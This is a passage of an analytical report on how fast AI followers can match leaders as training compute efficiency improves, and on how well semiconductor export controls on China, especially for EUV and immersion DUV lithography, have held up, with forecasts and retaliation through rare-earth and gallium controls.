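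Suppose the compute needed to build a given model falls by a factor of *r* each year, and a follower has one tenth of the leader's compute. The follower can match the leader's current model once the requirement has fallen tenfold. If that takes *t* years, then *r*^*t* = 10, so *t* = log(10)/log(*r*). With *r* = 3, the follower trails by about 2.1 years.

Researchers disagree widely about *r*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about 3, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22 for a similar measure, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It also cites an earlier finding that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

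Anson Ho's best guess is much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he puts *r* at around 10 for all training compute, including the later stages of training that most estimates miss, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far.

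| *r* | Basis | Lag with one tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's interval | 3.3 years |
| 3.22 | Price of running models, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.0 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 1 year |
| 50 | High end of Ho's interval | 7 months |
| 60 | MIRI's estimate for followers | 7 months |

The formula assumes that both developers' budgets stay fixed, that the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does, and that *r* is the same for small and large training runs. None of these assumptions is quite true. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If both developers' budgets grew that fast, the lag would be log(10)/log(5*r*), or about ten months with *r* = 3 and seven months with *r* = 10. The average gap between American and Chinese models is also seven months,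 but this could easily be a coincidence. Nobody knows the ratio between the leading developers' budgets, and China's falling share of compute suggests that its developers have not kept pace.

Followers can also save compute by training on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Ho describes, a distilled language model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities using about 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation would shorten the lag, while secrecy and improvements that work better at large scale would lengthen it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more compute over its predecessor as training runs grew, from about 6-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. But those experiments were tiny compared with today's largest training runs,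 which exceed 10^26 operations.

The formula also describes only how long a follower takes to reach the leader's old model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the leader benefits from the same improvements. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could therefore afford to train one, which the paper calls the access effect. A developer who still had $1,000 could also train something better, which it calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders should therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, unless performance hits a ceiling.

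This reply helps more when the concern is who has the best model than when a particular capability is dangerous in itself. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a better model elsewhere doesn't make it safe. Pilz and colleagues hoped that leaders could use their stronger models to build defences, but thought this might be much harder in biotechnology than in cybersecurity. Some capabilities also never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

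A follower may not have to train a model, because some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI, the best of these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Serving such a model to millions of people still takes a lot of chips, but using it on a small scale does not.

A regulator's choice of target therefore matters a good deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with *r* at about 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. To catch every training run at a fixed level of capability, a regulator would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. A regulator who wanted to see new capabilities first appear could watch the largest developers, and would have some time to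 prepare before others caught up. With *r* at 10 and a tenfold lead in compute, the formula gives about a year to prepare, or less if the leader publishes its weights.

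## How well do chokepoints last once they are used?

Withholding an input gives China a reason to make it at home, so a chokepoint may weaken once governments use it. In January 2021, Khan forecast that China would not develop commercial EUV machines for at least a decade, if ever, and that strict controls on equipment would make China's advanced fab capacity "freeze in place or even shrink". Almost six years later, the EUV forecast looks sound. Chinese fabs have kept advancing, but the supplier countries never imposed controls as strict as those Khan had in mind.

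### The basis for CSET's forecasts

Khan reasoned partly from ASML's history. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and took another decade to make the technology ready for mass production. China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was far behind ASML. It was planning an immersion DUV machine for 28 nm chips, which Khan expected to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading machines.

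In March 2021 Will Hunt, Khan and Peterson followed up with CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They named five things that could help China catch up: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, experienced engineers, and fabs willing to test Chinese machines. The seven industry experts they surveyed rated skilled people as the most important input, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined.

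The survey is weak evidence about dates. With seven respondents, one or two unusual answers can change the result. Hunt and colleagues asked when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) criticise that wording as vague in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. One expert might have pictured a company exporting cheap machines for old nodes, while another might have pictured a rival to ASML in EUV.

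### Gains outside lithography

As Khan expected, China has made most of its progress outside lithography. CSET has compared world market shares in 2019 and 2024.

| Equipment | Change in China's share (percentage points) | China's share in 2024 | Largest supplier in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers for linear and discrete chips | +24 | 69% | China |
| Dry stripping (removes used photoresist) | +17 | 35% | China and Japan, tied |
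| Dry etching | +9 | 11% | United States, 59% |
| Polishing | +8 | almost 11% in 2023 | United States, 60% |
| Deposition | +6 | 7% | United States, 61% |
| Tools for advanced packaging | +4 | 7% | United States, 65% |
| Lithography | near zero | at most 4% | Netherlands, 79% |

China gained most in the simplest machines. Even within deposition, it held less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer tools, the most advanced kind.

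Market share lags behind technical progress, and these figures leave out machines that a company builds only for its own use, as Huawei may be doing. The figures also depend on where companies are headquartered. Mattson, the leading supplier of dry stripping tools, operates from the United States but has a Chinese owner.

Chinese toolmakers do better in their home market. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts their share of equipment bought in China at 9.6 percent in 2023 and cites another estimate of 15 percent. The brokerage Huatai Securities estimated 21 percent for the second quarter of 2025, up six percentage points from a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

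### Prototypes, deliveries and mass production in lithography

A prototype lithography machine is a long way from one that a fab can rely on, though news reports often treat any new Chinese machine as a breakthrough. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020. Much of the time in between went into making the machines fast, accurate and reliable.

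China's EUV machine is still a prototype. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project involving Huawei had built a machine that could produce EUV light but had not made working chips. According to the AI Futures Project, the team relied on parts from old ASML machines and on former ASML employees. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to copy them.

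In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source. Wallstreetcn's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%* reported that staff at the stand said 90 percent of it was Chinese. They said it could support test exposures, but that mass production was three to five years away. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main problems.

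Langdao Silex's prototype EUV light source produces just over 15 watts, whereas ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). A weak source slows production because each exposure takes longer. The prototype turns about 2 percent of the power of a 1,000-watt laser into EUV light, so at that efficiency a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 12,500 watts. China would still have to supply the mirrors and the rest of the machine. Jo (2026) is similarly cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

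China is further along with immersion DUV. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was reported to be producing Chinese machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. It had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Its planned customers included SMIC, China's largest foundry, and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

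The newspaper's source called this mass production, but also said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares the five machines with ASML's 130 a year. "Limited commercial deployment", a phrase from *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026), is more accurate than "mass production". The machines are also late. In 2020 a Chinese technology site expected SMEE to deliver its 28 nm machine in 2021 or 2022.

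### Does the July news contradict the forecasts?

Low and colleagues try to avoid the vagueness of the 2021 survey by forecasting when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use. Their two milestones are immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm production and EUV machines capable of 5 nm.

One of their methods estimates China's timeline by assuming it will need as long as the world industry did, which took 23 years to get from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, while starting from 2021, when the effort became serious, gives 2044.

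Their other method starts from China's latest machine, a 2025 EUV prototype, which they judge comparable to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008. Those tools came 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production, so at the same pace China would reach it between 2037 and 2039.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, 2021 | no date | commercial machines in 2031 at the earliest |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
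| AI Futures Project, from industry history | 7 nm at scale, 2032–2038 | 5 nm at scale, 2038–2044 |
| AI Futures Project, from matching machines | 7 nm at scale, 2033–2036 | 5 nm at scale, 2037–2039 |

Patel's forecast is compatible with the others, since ASML's EUV machines were arguably "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019.

The AI Futures Project's ranges are based almost entirely on the experience of one company, ASML. China could go faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin droplets, and China can go straight to tin. China also has a state fund planning to invest $48 billion in chips, with lithography among its targets. But ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already world leaders, while China has no equivalents. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of photoresists even for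 older types of DUV.

The July news fits these forecasts. Low and colleagues placed Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype at the stage ASML had reached in 2007, two years before ASML shipped the first machine in its main immersion line. At the same pace, a comparable Chinese machine would ship in 2027. If Aishengna delivers in 2026, China will be about a year ahead of that schedule, and moving the forecast up by a year would still put 7 nm production at scale between 2032 and 2035.

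The industry's history gives even less reason to expect a speed-up. ASML took 13 years to get from its first DUV machine to its first immersion machine, in 2004. SMEE sold its first DUV machine in 2011, so China will have taken 15 years. Chinese chip executives are aiming only for a trial 7 nm line with all-Chinese equipment by 2030. In March 2026 they called for a national effort to create a domestic ASML, according to TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026).

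*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, from the American research organisation RAND, compares expert panels with crowdsourced forecasting. The AI Futures Project finds that RAND's forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Aishengna's machines could settle a question about whether China will build any immersion lithography machine, but not a question about mass production.

A few years ago, the bank UBS found that China was nowhere near making several critical types of chipmaking equipment, especially for advanced nodes. In its survey, 70 percent of respondents rated Chinese equipment worse than foreign equipment on stability, precision and reliability, according to DIIS's *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*. Five machines that still need testing are not enough evidence to overturn that assessment for advanced nodes. Repeat orders from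 SMIC would be much stronger evidence that Chinese lithography has improved.

### What happened to China's fabs

SMIC was making small numbers of 14 nm chips when Khan wrote. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor, although American rules had aimed to stop both companies at 10 nm. CSIS called the chip a legitimate breakthrough. SMIC made it by pushing ASML's immersion DUV machines beyond their intended use, which often makes yields (the share of chips that work) low and inconsistent, according to American Affairs. SMIC has also been trying to make 5 nm chips, but as of June 2026 it had apparently not achieved a viable yield.

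China's advanced capacity therefore grew. But Khan's forecast was based on the assumption that the supplier countries would withhold immersion DUV machines, and they mostly did not. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024, because the rules only barred sales of certain models to named Chinese companies. TrendForce puts the share at about 70 percent. It also reports that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading suppliers that year, 66 percent more than in 2022.

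The growth of Chinese fabs is evidence only against the controls that governments adopted. Khan proposed different ones, and nobody knows whether they would have worked. The EUV ban has so far held China at about 7 nm, as Khan expected.

SMIC has also not caught up with the leading chipmakers. In 2021 its best node was three generations and six years behind. In June 2026 its best node was 7 nm, which TSMC had reached in 2018, while TSMC was making 2 nm chips. SMIC was still three generations behind, and the gap in time had grown to about eight years.

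For AI, the number of chips matters as much as the node. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Some of Huawei's chips also depended on foreign parts. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processors from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was developing its own HBM, but Huawei was still using stockpiled foreign parts.

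By October 2026, Huawei's Xu Zhijun was claiming that Huawei had a larger share of the Chinese AI chip market than Nvidia, according to Wallstreetcn. But the US and Chinese governments had both restricted Nvidia's sales in China, so Huawei could have overtaken it without making many more chips. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that the equipment controls have significantly set back China's AI chipmaking.

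### Do controls speed up domestic substitution?

The best argument that using a chokepoint weakens it comes from CSET's list of what China's toolmakers lacked. Lithography machines improve when fabs run real wafers through them and report the faults, but Chinese fabs had little reason to help domestic toolmakers this way while they could buy better machines abroad. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese lithography machine. By restricting purchases of foreign machines, export controls give Chinese fabs a reason to try domestic ones.

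CSET now thinks this has "almost certainly" helped raise demand for Chinese equipment. The timing fits in some cases. For example, China's share of the market for polishing tools rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the United States tightened its controls. Lost sales also leave foreign toolmakers with less to spend on research.

Even the fear of controls can lead a company to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The memory maker YMTC began removing American equipment from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time.

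Allen replies that China's drive began long before the controls. A 2006 plan set a goal of self-sufficiency in chips, and a 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Eight listed Chinese toolmakers were increasing their research spending very fast before the controls, and that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, where the United States had no controls. In Allen's view, the complexity of a technology predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

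Allen accepts that controls made China more determined to replace foreign equipment, but argues that determination is not enough to succeed. Before October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally still buy American components and hire American experts. The earlier controls may therefore have motivated them more without cutting off this help, much of which the later controls removed.

These arguments rest on different counterfactuals. Critics of the controls need to show that Chinese fabs would have bought fewer Chinese machines without the controls. The rise in sales of these machines after 2022 doesn't show this, because subsidies and total demand were also rising. Allen needs to show what Chinese toolmakers would have achieved with the same subsidies and continued foreign help. Solar cells are a poor guide to this because the equipment for making them is much simpler, and because governments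 tend to control the technologies that are hardest to copy. Allen's research figures also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where the controls may have had the most effect.

A fairer test would compare how quickly Chinese fabs making similar chips switched to Chinese equipment with and without controls. Stockpiling would complicate even this, because a fab that expects controls may first buy more foreign machines. On present evidence, controls have probably sped up substitution in simpler equipment. They have also increased Chinese companies' efforts to develop lithography machines, but those efforts have yet to produce many usable ones.

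Controls can also drive foreign companies away from American suppliers. CSET warned in 2022 that extending American rules to foreign-made goods would encourage manufacturers to design their products without American technology. Allen later heard from industry sources that Chinese customers were asking toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

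American toolmakers have also moved production abroad. In 2016 the top three sold about 1.1 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio had reached 3.1. Some of this shift predates the controls, since companies also wanted to be near Asian customers and engineers. But industry sources told Allen that much of it began as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only exports from the United States.

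### China's own chokepoints

Khan also considered how China might retaliate. China dominated the production of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, but Khan judged the risk "only moderate" because most chips use silicon wafers instead and producers elsewhere could expand. Khan was more concerned about rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking and in magnets, because China processed nearly all the world's supply. Khan thought "drastic action" against foreign companies, such as trade bans or heavy penalties, was unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of China.

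China has since restricted exports of all these materials. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a day after Washington announced its controls on HBM. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Some carmakers, including Ford, had to pause production because they couldn't get enough magnets.

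China's rare-earth controls won concessions from the United States. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of EDA software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. That October China announced much broader rules, which covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new rules for a year, along with its ban on gallium and germanium sales, and the United States suspended a rule extending its Entity List to companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

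Khan's reasoning about gallium may still be right, since other countries could eventually produce more of it. After China briefly restricted rare earths in 2010, its share of the world's rare earth mining fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and a carmaker without magnets has to stop production within weeks. China could therefore win concessions from the United States long before other countries had replaced its supplies.
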